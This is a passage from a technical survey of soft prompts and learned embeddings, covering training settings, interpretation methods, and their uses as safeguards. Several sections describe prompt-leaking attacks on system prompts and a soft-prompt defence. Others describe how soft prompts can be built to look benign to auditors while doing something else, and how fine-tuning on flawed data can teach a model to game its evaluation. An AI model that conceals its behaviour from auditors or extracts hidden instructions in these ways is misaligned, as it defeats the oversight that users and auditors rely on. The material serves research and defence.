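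Their clearest failure was the "cat" run, in which 30 vectors on each side turned the cat into a person while the optimiser was raising the aesthetic score. The set-up helps to explain this. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a good picture of a person scores as well as an equally good picture of a cat. The matched-averages penalty is also weak, even with 60 inserted vectors. If their average is 25 away from the prompt's average, the penalty is 0.12, while IPGO's average gain in aesthetic score was 0.85.

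Ye and colleagues blame the number of vectors, but that may not be the main cause, because they report no run of "cat" with fewer vectors or with a reward that takes the prompt as input.

### Learning rate

Published learning rates vary widely. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.00005, while Janusko and colleagues used 0.03, 600 times as high. *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the embeddings of a written prompt, used 0.01 for models of about 1.5 billion weights and 0.001 for models of 7 billion or more.

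Part of the range in learning rates may come from the scale of the embeddings. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each coordinate by roughly the learning rate per update. Word embeddings in Qwen2.5-1.5B have an average length of 1.03 and 1,536 coordinates, so a typical coordinate is about 1.03/√1536 ≈ 0.026. At a learning rate of 0.01, one update can change it by more than a third. In Gemma-2-2B a typical coordinate is about 1.7, and the same update changes it by about 0.6%. A learning rate copied from another model is therefore worth checking against the size of a typical coordinate in the new one.

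A learning rate that is too high can destroy the model's output. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) retrained a soft prompt for a Qwen mathematics model at 1,000 times the normal rate, and accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 72.3% to 4.2%. A rate that is too low leaves the vectors near their starting values. Huang and colleagues trained on ten examples in batches of eight for 300 epochs, or about 600 updates. At their rate, no coordinate could move more than about 0.03, compared with a spread of 0.02 in the random starting values.

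### Stopping point

Hou and colleagues trained for 5 to 10 epochs and stopped early to avoid overfitting. The training objective can be a poor guide to when to stop. In the object-detection experiments, vectors initialized to the average of the vocabulary reached the lowest validation loss in every domain but had the lowest average detection score. The researchers advise choosing the stopping point by the task score.

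Even the task score is unreliable when the validation set is tiny, because with many settings to compare, the best score is often due to luck. The same researchers repeated their method on Gemma-4-12B, holding back part of each ten-image training set to choose between settings. The chosen settings beat the frozen model by an average of 11.0 points on the held-back images but 0.8 on the test images. In one domain, the chosen setting scored 13.7 to the frozen model's 2.8 on the held-back images, then 3.7 to its 6.6 on the test images.

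Stopping early matters most when the frozen model can already do the task. The researchers also trained soft prompts for a robot-control model in simulation, using ten demonstrations per task. On opening a drawer, the frozen model succeeded 30.0% of the time. Training the soft prompt for 2,000 steps lowered this to 21.7%, while stopping at 750 steps raised it to 45.0%. They chose 750 steps using one random seed, then ran three seeds. On two tasks where the frozen model succeeded only 5% of the time, the full 2,000 steps raised success to 23.3% and 31.7%.

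For image rewards, the highest score reached during training is a risky stopping rule. In the "cat" run, the highest-scoring image may well have been one of the pictures of people.

### Watching the shape of the soft prompt

Huang and colleagues look for signs of good training in how the vectors of a soft prompt are arranged. They treat each vector as a point and connect all pairs of points closer than some distance, which they gradually increase. At first every point is separate, then the points merge into groups, and sometimes they form loops that later fill in. Persistent homology, a method from topology, records the distances at which each group or loop appears and disappears, and the difference between them is its lifespan.

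In Gemma-2B, accuracy rose with the average lifespan of the groups (a rank correlation of 0.87) and fell slightly with the number of loops (−0.32). Huang and colleagues conclude that good soft prompts are stable and compact. But the first correlation fits "compact" badly, because every point exists from distance zero, so a group's lifespan is the distance at which it merges with another, and a longer lifespan means that the vectors are further apart. If the data points are snapshots taken during training, the correlation could also reflect training time, since accuracy and the distances would both grow over time.

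They then add two terms to the training loss. The first is the variance of each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour, which evens out the spacing. If three vectors have nearest neighbours at distances of 1, 1 and 4, the mean is 2 and the variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The second term works on every pair of vectors:

max(0, δ − D)² + max(0, D − ζ)²

where D is the distance between the two vectors, and δ and ζ are a short and a long distance estimated from all the pairs. It pushes apart vectors that are too close and pulls together vectors that are too far apart, so it favours compactness only beyond ζ.

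With both terms, Gemma-2B fitted a single school mathematics problem from GSM8K in 88 iterations instead of 154. Training did not converge when the added terms had ten times their default weight. Compared with plain soft prompts, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.2% to 20.5% for Gemma-2B and from 72.0% to 77.2% for Qwen1.5-14B. The gains over the best rival method were below one point. Each test used 100 problems, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the tables give no spread between runs. The added loss may make training faster, but the evidence that it improves the final result is weak.

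### A short test protocol

Five checks catch most of the faults described so far. They need only a few extra runs.

| Check | What to do | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Train again from other seeds. For an image model, also generate from new starting noise. | A lucky training run, or vectors that work for only one picture |
| Held-out prompts | Use the vectors with prompts or data from another source. | Vectors that fit the training wording or data too closely |
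| A reward not used in training | Score the results with a different measure, as in the Null-TTA experiments. | Reward hacking, or a target that ignores something the user wants |
| The prompt without the vectors | Run the frozen model alone, then with untrained random vectors. | Vectors that do harm, or a gain that has nothing to do with what they learned |
| Vector length | Compare the vectors with ordinary ones at the same point in the model. | Inflated vectors that will not combine with other words |

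The first check has to include retraining the soft prompt. In the object-detection study, one trained prompt's score varied by at most about half a point on average over three tests. Retraining the prompt from other seeds gave scores with a standard deviation between 12% and 43% of the mean, depending on the domain.

Untrained random vectors are a useful control because they can change a model's behaviour a lot. *From Noise to Diversity* draws each coordinate at random, with the same mean and spread as the model's embedding table. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, solved 34.4% of the 500 competition problems when the researchers gave it an unfamiliar chat format, and 61.6% when they also put random vectors before the prompt. Hou and colleagues raised the same model from 14.7% to 59.0% on problems from this benchmark by optimising the embeddings of a written prompt. The prompts and settings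 differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but without a random control it is hard to know how much of Hou and colleagues' gain came from learning.

In other cases training clearly helps. Janusko and colleagues found that trained vectors beat untrained ones in nearly every combination of model and rating, even when they rescaled the untrained vectors to the average length of a word embedding.

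### Diagnosing the "cat" run

Suppose a user repeats the "cat" experiment, saves the vectors at several points, and uses each saved set to generate 20 images from new starting noise. The figures are invented.

| Vectors | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIP fit to "cat" | Images showing a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.26 | 20 of 20 |
| Epoch 15 | 5.7 | 0.26 | 19 of 20 |
| Epoch 30 | 6.3 | 0.21 | 8 of 20 |
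| Epoch 50 | 6.9 | 0.17 | 1 of 20 |

The frozen model reliably draws cats without the learned vectors, so the vectors cause the change. The cat also disappears with new starting noise, so the fault isn't limited to one picture. The CLIP score, which the optimisation doesn't use, starts to fall after epoch 15 while the aesthetic score it targets keeps rising, so the later gains are made by losing the subject.

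The user then puts the epoch-50 vectors around "a teapot" and "a bridge". If people appear in these images too, the vectors now describe a subject of their own and will override most prompts. If the images still show a teapot and a bridge, the fault is specific to "cat", and a longer prompt might be enough to prevent it.

In a length check, IPGO's vectors can look far too long beside CLIP's word embeddings, but that is not a reason to limit their length further. IPGO inserts them after the text encoder, where ordinary vectors are probably even longer.

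The quickest fix is to go back to the vectors from epoch 15. To find the cause, the user can then do two more runs, one with five vectors on each side and one with the CLIP score added to the reward. If only the second keeps the cat, the reward caused the problem rather than the number of vectors.

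## Finding out what a learned vector means

Output tests show how learned vectors behave, but only in the cases tested. Anyone publishing a soft prompt, or installing one made by a stranger, would also want to interpret the vectors directly.

The obvious way to interpret a learned vector is to compare it with every row of the embedding table and find the closest token. This takes seconds and always returns something. Lester and colleagues found that some of the words were related to the task, but the string as a whole made little sense.

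### Nearest words that describe another task

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the words can also be plainly wrong. They trained soft prompts to do one job while reading as a description of another, by adding a second term to the loss:

task loss + γ · ‖P − E‖² / L

Here P is the soft prompt, E the word embeddings of a chosen text, L the number of vectors and γ a weight, usually 0.01. The frozen model was GPT-2 Large. The 62 texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences, and each soft prompt started from the embeddings of its text. In the table, an overlap of 100 means the nearest words matched the chosen text exactly.

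| Task | Accuracy without the second term | Accuracy with it | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted film reviews into five grades as well as an unrestricted one did, but the words nearest its vectors formed a line of code for keeping a number between two limits. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task reduced accuracy about as much as pulling them towards an irrelevant text.

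Looking up the vocabulary word nearest to a learned vector fails because it discards most of the information in the vector. If the vocabulary were points on a line, with "cat" at 0 and the next word at 1, every number between 0 and 0.5 would be read as "cat". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the model's later layers can turn a small difference between vectors into a very different output. When soft prompts were trained so that lookup returned unrelated text, the loss in accuracy was smaller in larger models, at 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

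Khashabi and colleagues deliberately steered the vectors toward misleading readings, so they showed that such readings are easy to produce, but not how often ordinary training produces them. That ease is already a problem for audits. In their example, a company ranks job applicants with a soft prompt biased against a minority group, and reassures its customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, which describe a fair ranking.

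### 4,800 embeddings beside the wrong word

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested whether a vector learned for a visual subject resembles an existing word. They used three frozen models that read text: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images, OWL-v2, which finds objects in them, and a version of CLIP that classifies them. The 40 subjects ranged from cats and laptops to one particular toy duck, with eight training pictures each. Every run started from the embedding of a real word, the anchor, and had to stay near it:

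‖v − a‖ ≤ δ · D

Here v is the learned vector, a is the anchor, and D is the distance from the anchor to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. The limit δ was 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Whenever a step took a vector past the limit, the program moved it back to the limit. Forty subjects, ten anchors, three models and four limits make 4,800 embeddings.

When δ is 0.5 or less, looking up the nearest word can only return the anchor. The learned vector is at most half of D from the anchor, and every other word is at least D from the anchor, so the vector is at least half of D from every other word.

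Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5 in all three models, so a good vector for almost any subject can be found near almost any word. Stable Diffusion drew a vase from a vector whose nearest word was "cat". Vectors anchored to the word for their subject did no better than vectors anchored to unrelated words.

The researchers also stopped the text encoder early to see which layers introduced the subject. With a sombrero vector anchored to "strawberry", the early layers alone produced pictures of strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only once the last layers ran.

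The learned vectors also transferred between models less well than words did. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a matrix from one model's word embeddings to another's on more than 40,000 shared words. Real words left out of the fit worked almost as well after translation as the second model's own, even with some random noise added, but learned vectors lost much of their performance. Without the distance limit, vectors from the classifier reached up to 84% of native performance in the image generator on common subjects such as trains and horses, but missed the details of individual objects. Vectors from the detector never passed 30% in either of the other models.

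Trabucco and colleagues compare the learned vectors to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier misread it. The transfer results support this comparison, since random displacements survived translation and optimised ones did not. But the test of generated pictures was coarse, because CLIP only had to pick the right subject out of ten. The study also did not test whether pictures made with the vectors matched longer prompts. The choice of word may matter more for those prompts, as it did in directional textual inversion, where a pull towards the class word improved the fit to the prompt.

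### A soft prompt that instructions could not replace

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, from November 2026, measures how much a soft prompt can do without being readable. The teacher is a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student is the same model before that training. The researchers collect the teacher's solutions, keep those that pass an automatic check, and train 256 vectors to maximize the likelihood that the frozen student assigns to those solutions.

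In 22 of 23 pairs, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the teacher's gain in score. When the teacher was DeepSWE, a coding model, the student solved 24.9% of the tasks in a software benchmark on its own and 45.7% with the soft prompt. The teacher solved 44.1%. The researchers picked the best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so these figures are somewhat inflated. They also combined four independently trained prompts, for mathematics, code, science and following instructions, by placing them one after another. This raised the student's average score on four benchmarks from 50.4 to 67.8, the same score as retraining the student's weights with all four teachers.

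Looking up the nearest word to each vector did not help interpret these prompts, because for nearly every vector it returned the randomly sampled token the vector had started from. This happened even though the vectors in five of the six models examined had turned far from their starting tokens, to a median cosine similarity between 0.25 and 0.34.

The researchers then compared the models' next-token probabilities directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

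KL(T‖A) = Σ_w T(w) · ln(T(w) / A(w))

T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, A(w) is the other model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives "But" 0.6 and "Thus" 0.4, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.38. If a soft prompt moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to about 0.02, so the prompt has closed 1 − 0.02/0.38 ≈ 95% of the gap.

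The detailed test used the soft prompt for GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-weight model, and 100 mathematics questions kept out of training. All the models read the same answers, so only their predictions differed, and the researchers averaged the divergence over every position. On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt lowered the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap, while the untrained starting vectors closed 2%. GPT-OSS was also the only model whose vectors barely changed direction (a cosine similarity of 0.999), so comparing directions could not reveal the change that mattered.

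The prompted student became more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". In other words, it questioned a result before building on it. The researchers then put that into an ordinary instruction, in the same position as the soft prompt:

| What the student received | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The soft prompt | 86.8% |
| An instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
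| A longer version, adding a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| An instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| A higher reasoning-effort setting | 0.0% |

When attention was blocked so that only the answer tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of its improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the input tokens could. The 80% fell to 28% when, at one layer, all the answer tokens were given the same average of what they would have read from the soft prompt. Different points in the answer evidently draw different information from the vectors, and one sentence of general advice may be unable to supply it.

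The researchers conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words, but their evidence is narrower than that. They tried three handwritten instructions for a single soft prompt, did not search for a better text, and reported no confidence intervals. Their measure is strict because it counts every difference in phrasing, and they give no scores for whether the instructions helped the student solve problems. The result does show that a correct summary of what a soft prompt does can be nearly useless as a substitute for it.

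### Training a translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. For each of 539 language tasks with human-written instructions, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model with LoRA to take the vectors as input and write the instruction. They enlarged the training set with ten paraphrases of each instruction.

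For each of 96 new tasks, the translator generated ten texts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on that task's training examples. They gave it to the frozen model as a written prompt and scored the output by its overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The translations averaged 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.70. InSPEcT, an earlier method that needs no trained translator, reached 13%.

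The 32% figure understates how well the translator works, because the original instructions scored only about 0.24 in a separate check on the training tasks. The translations therefore seem to convey most of what a plain task description can, and the remaining gap is between any such description and a trained soft prompt. The translations also worked with GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company, so they do not depend on quirks of Llama.

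The translator's failures are more of a problem because they read as well as its successes. Given a soft prompt that graded film reviews, it wrote an instruction for sorting messages into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also acknowledge that their translator can only describe what a task is. Its training included no descriptions of how a soft prompt solves a task and no soft prompts with a concealed purpose.

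### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt and colleagues asked the frozen model itself what a learned vector means. Their method, neologism learning, is the counterpart of textual inversion for language models, and they used it on Gemma-3-4B. Each training example is a question followed by a request for an answer with the target trait. It comes with a chosen response, which shows the trait, and a rejected one, which is the model's normal answer. They used 2,100 examples for each of seven traits.

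The simpler objective is the likelihood of the chosen response, as in ordinary soft prompts. The second, called APO-up, uses both responses. Let Δ_c be the rise in the log-probability of the chosen response since training began, and Δ_r the same for the rejected one. In its usual form (the paper misprints one sign) the loss is

−ln σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − ln σ(βΔ_c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets the scale. The first term falls as the gap between the two responses widens, and the second as the chosen response becomes more likely in its own right. With β = 1 the loss starts at 1.39. If Δ_c reaches 2 and Δ_r falls to −1, it drops to 0.18. If training only pushes the rejected response down by 3, the loss stays at 0.74, so the optimiser can't succeed just by suppressing normal answers.

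On the scale from the length-penalty test, where 100% means matching the training examples, the new words averaged 92% when trained with APO-up and 70% when trained with likelihood alone. The difference was largest for overusing the word "like" (103% and 30%). On the five traits where it was tried, a written prompt with ten examples moved the same model only 46% of the way.

New words can also capture a trait that is hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one to elicit answers that a stronger model, Gemini, gives a higher probability than a reference answer. The new word succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples.

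The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant by requesting synonyms and by running a 12-question survey, supplying the opening words of each answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the survey answers into one instruction. To check the results, the researchers replaced the new word with the synonym or the instruction and measured the same trait again, which they call plug-in evaluation.

| Trait | New word | Condensed instruction | Best synonym |
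|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overusing "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the word used to initialize the token. The token for overusing "like" started as the word "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for wrong answers also started as "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny" and "little".

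The condensed instructions did much better, but may not come from Gemma's knowledge of the word. The survey questions contain the new word, so Gemma's answers already show the trait, and Gemini can copy the behaviour from the transcript. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

When asked for synonyms of the learned word for single-sentence answers, Gemma falsely said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and one synonym it suggested was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, and it shows that a text can pass plug-in evaluation even if a human reader learns nothing from it.

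### Recovering a prompt that is already known

A translation of a learned vector into words is best tested where the right answer is known. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) builds such a case from subliminal learning. For example, a model with a written instruction to love cats continues sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers can come to prefer cats, although the numbers contain no reference to cats.

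In theory the data identify the instruction. For any candidate prompt, the expected loss on the data equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the model's output under the true prompt and under the candidate. The divergence is never negative, so no prompt can fit better than the true one. Hu and colleagues search for it as follows:

1. Train 128 vectors on the number sequences, in the place where a chat model reads its standing instructions.
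2. Ask the same frozen model to repeat its instructions.
3. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best texts so far, put each extended text into the model as ordinary words, and keep the four that fit 256 training examples best.
4. Repeat for 12 rounds and return the best text found.

In 20 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, with cats, dogs, eagles and owls, the recovered text named the right animal 18 times. With the recovered texts as its instructions, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the true instruction and 5% by default. None of the seven other search methods, which don't involve questioning the model about a soft prompt, ever named the animal.

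Some of those methods still fitted the data fairly well. The loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.437 with the one found by Hu and colleagues' search. One rival method reached 0.452 with gibberish, so a low loss does not mean that a text is meaningful.

By the same calculation, the recovered texts closed about 76% of the gap between no prompt and the true one, while the handwritten instructions for GPT-OSS closed about 2% of theirs. Part of the difference comes from the search. But a written instruction had produced the number sequences, so a written equivalent had to exist, whereas behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning may not have one.

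### What a faithful translation would have to demonstrate

The text description has to produce the same behaviour as the vectors when it replaces them in the model, over many kinds of input. Plug-in evaluation checks this for one chosen trait, so it would miss a second effect that the description leaves out. Comparing whole next-token distributions, as in the GPT-OSS test, is stricter and more informative.

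The text's content also has to come from the vectors. In the object-detection experiments of *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the recipe that turned soft prompts into instructions scored almost as well without the soft prompts. Hu and colleagues ran a control using pairs of better and worse responses. When they selected pairs to carry a hidden trait, such as flattery, at least one of three runs usually produced a text that described the trait, whereas randomly selected pairs almost always gave generic instructions. Even the successful texts contained invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a text about flattery.

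Completeness is the hardest requirement. The number experiment comes closest to testing it, because the visible task was continuing sequences and the text revealed something else. But Hu and colleagues warn that a single text may capture only the most prominent effects. Their search also needs the training data, which may not be available for a stranger's soft prompt. An auditor could generate substitute data by running the model with the vectors, but this would show only the behaviour triggered by the inputs the auditor tried.

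An audit must also work when the maker of a soft prompt wants to deceive the auditor. Khashabi and colleagues showed that the maker can choose which words are nearest to the vectors. The maker could presumably also train the vectors so that the model describes itself as harmless when asked, though none of these experiments tested this. A description is therefore good evidence of a harmful trait if it names the trait and produces it when used in place of the vectors, but a harmless description is only weak evidence that the vectors do nothing else.

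## Learned embeddings as safeguards, and the risks of sharing them

The operator of a frozen generator controls its input and can add learned vectors that make its output safer or fairer. Someone who runs the same open model themselves can leave those vectors out, so these safeguards suit hosted services better than downloadable models.

### A fairer word for "doctor"

Image models repeat the biases of their training pictures, for example in the gender of the people they draw for "doctor" and "nurse". To reduce this bias, Gal and colleagues ran textual inversion on a small, deliberately diverse set of pictures of doctors and used the resulting pseudo-word in place of "doctor". Varied people in the pictures should make the learned vector less likely to encode a particular gender or ethnicity, much as varied backgrounds make it less likely to encode the setting.

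Their unselected samples show a wider range of people. But they measured neither the bias nor the image quality, so the size of the improvement and any loss of quality are unknown.

Later methods learn separate "inclusive" tokens to add to a prompt. *AITTI* (2024) has one each for gender, race and age, and adapts them to the noun in the prompt. *FairQueue* (2024) examined an earlier method, ITI-GEN, which learns its tokens from reference photographs, and found that a moderate number of its images were degraded or showed something unrelated, such as a dog or several distorted faces. The learned tokens drew attention to the background and made words like "of" and "a" unusually active. Writing the attribute into the prompt worked well when the attribute had a clear name.

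### Safety as a direction in the encoded prompt

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* that a "safe" pseudo-word would work poorly. A pseudo-word stands for one specific thing, and the text encoder mixes every word with its neighbours, so a single token is poorly suited to representing a property of the whole picture. However, they did not compare their method with a learned safety token, and *PromptGuard* (2025) uses several. It trains them separately, towards safer versions of unsafe images, and appends them all to the user's prompt.

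Li and colleagues learn a direction d and add it to the entire encoded prompt P:

P′ = P + βd

where β sets the strength. Subtracting the encoded prompt "a person" from "a person wearing clothes" also gives a direction, but adding it changed much else in the picture. They therefore train d against the frozen model's own predictions:

1. Choose a base prompt that describes unsafe content, such as "an image of nudity", and a name for the concept, such as "nude".
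2. Predict the noise with the concept's name and with no prompt, and compute the target ε_∅ − w(ε_concept − ε_∅). This is ordinary guidance with the sign reversed.
3. Predict the noise from the base prompt with d added, and adjust d to bring this prediction closer to the target.
4. Continue to the next denoising step with the updated d.

If one value of the predicted noise is 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with the concept, setting w to 3 gives a target of 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.10. Training does not require any unsafe pictures.

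Learning all 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers in d freely often distorted the images. Li and colleagues instead build d by multiplying a column of 77 numbers by a row of 768, which leaves 845 to learn. All 77 positions then move along the same line, each by its own amount.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 inappropriate prompts from real users. Two image classifiers flagged 40% of the original model's pictures and 12% of those made with the direction added. Listing the unwanted concepts in place of the empty prompt gave 19%, and ESD, a method that fine-tunes the model's weights, gave 18%. On 250 adversarial prompts about violence, the flagged share fell from 97.6% to 11.6%. On 95 about nudity, it was still 31.6%, compared with 53.7% for the best rival method.

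Images generated from ordinary captions got only slightly worse. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones (lower is better), rose from 14.30 to 15.13, and the CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell from 0.2626 to 0.2588. ESD did more damage, with an FID of 17.34 and a CLIP score of 0.2381.

The same procedure can produce a direction towards "male", "female" or a racial group. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", the system picks one of these directions at random for each image. Li and colleagues scored the imbalance over 36 professions from 0 (even) to 1 (only one group). With this method, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.19 for gender and from 0.55 to 0.13 for race. With two genders, a score of 0.68 means about 84 of 100 images show the same gender, and 0.19 means about 60 do.

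The random choice is designed to produce an even split, while a fairer pseudo-word relies on the starting noise for variety. However, the random choice requires the operator to fix the groups and their shares in advance.

### Soft prompts against prompt leaking

Many chatbot applications run on a system prompt, hidden instructions that the developer places before every user's message. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and got 1,064 to reveal their system prompts. About half of those 1,064 had been instructed not to reveal them. A few of the leaked prompts contained passwords or access keys.

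In open models, the team found that successful attacks coincided with a shift in attention. From the first word of the reply, the model attended mostly to the attacker's message and hardly at all to the defensive instruction. Their remedy, AREA, keeps the system prompt and the instruction as ordinary text and places a soft prompt directly after them. Three terms train it:

- On harmless questions, the first word of the reply should attend more to the defensive instruction than to the user's message.
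- On attempts to extract the prompt, the model should give the refusal sentence that the instruction specifies.
- On harmless questions, the model's next-token probabilities should stay close to those it gives with no defence at all, as measured by the KL divergence.

Training used 200 general questions and 20 extraction attempts, and took about nine minutes per system prompt on one H200 graphics processor. The test set had 50 system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 harmless questions. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. PromptObfuscation and SysVec both replace the written system prompt with learned vectors.

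| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of answers | Consistency with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

AREA leaks slightly more than the two replacement methods, but it lowers quality by only about half a point, compared with two or three points for the others. It probably preserves quality better because a system prompt holds many rules, and a vector learned from a few example answers can't capture all of them.

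Yang and colleagues also attacked AREA repeatedly, each time keeping the attempts that came closest to the true system prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies were about as similar in meaning to the secret text as with a written instruction alone, though they mostly paraphrased it. A real attacker couldn't select attempts this way without already having the prompt, so this test is a worst case. Developers should still keep passwords and access keys out of system prompts.

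### A token for training on flawed data

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, from November 2026, uses a learned token during fine-tuning, when the weights change. It addresses the problem that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions.

Inoculation prompting, an existing remedy, puts a written instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every bad example during training. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows the behaviour much less when the instruction is absent. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6. The weakness of this method is that any user can type the instruction.

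The new method replaces the instruction with a token that users can't type:

1. Add a token to the frozen model, starting from the embedding of "thing", and train it on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers to the same question, as in neologism learning. This produces two vectors, about 20 kilobytes in total.
2. Freeze the token and fine-tune the model with LoRA. The token stands alone as the system prompt for the bad examples, and clean examples with other prompts make up the other half of the data.
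3. Delete the token before releasing the model.

The table gives the results for sports advice on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, in that order, with 27 to 32 billion weights. The bad answers also added historical background, a habit worth learning. GRAFT, a rival method, directs what the model learns from bad examples into extra weights and then deletes those weights.

| Method | Misaligned answers when a user types the written instruction or a variant (%) | Danger of advice with no such instruction (0 to 1) | Answers with historical background (%) |
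|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 |
| Written instruction, with clean examples | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 |
| Trained token | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 |
| GRAFT | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.11 | 89.2 / 12.7 / 75.7 |

The token matches the written instruction when nobody tries to trigger the behaviour, and it nearly eliminates the effect of the typed trigger. But on financial advice, the OLMo model kept the historical background in only 26.5% of answers with the token, compared with 47.2% with the written instruction.

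The token also worked on data that teach a model to game its evaluation, but it failed on flattery and harassment. A Qwen model trained on flattering answers with the token agreed with wrong solutions 27.4% of the time without any trigger, compared with 17.7% after training with the written instruction. A typed request for a cruel reply drew more harassment from a model trained with the token than from one trained with ordinary inoculation.

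The measurements suggest that the protection comes from the fine-tuned model rather than from the token's unusual embedding. On OLMo, the trained token stayed close to "thing" in the embedding table, yet typing "thing" did not bring the reckless advice back. The researchers then compared the model's internal state under the token with its states under about 1,040 typed prompts. They divided the distance to the nearest typed state by the usual gap between typed states. After fine-tuning, this ratio was 7.9 on Qwen, 2.7 on Gemma and 22.4 on OLMo. With the same token on the frozen models, it was 3.5, 0.8 and 1.3, and typed prompts rarely exceed about 2. The distance between a token's embedding and the vocabulary did not predict this separation.

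Training the token still mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned with an untrained copy of "thing" instead, typing the ordinary word "thing" brought back the bad advice on Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did.

The method hides the behaviour without deleting it. Putting the trained token back into the finished model restored the reckless advice, so the developer has to guard the 20-kilobyte file that contains it. Optimised inputs can also bring back behaviour that developers meant to remove, so anyone relying on a safeguard should test it against such inputs.

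### Tracing shared pseudo-words

For image models, people publish such files on purpose, and sites like Civitai and Hugging Face host pseudo-words for styles, objects and people. A file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 30 kilobytes, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Anyone can add the file to a public model and produce a convincing picture of a landmark on fire, a real person in an invented scene, or work in a living artist's style.

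*Catch You Everything Everywhere* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes making the pictures traceable by giving each person who downloads a pseudo-word a slightly different version. One network alters the embedding to carry an eight-bit message, the frozen image model generates pictures from it, and a second network reads the message from the pictures. The two networks are trained together to recover the message correctly and keep the pictures similar to those from the original pseudo-word. The gradient passes back through the last three denoising steps. With only one or two steps, the system read few messages correctly, although those runs had not finished converging.

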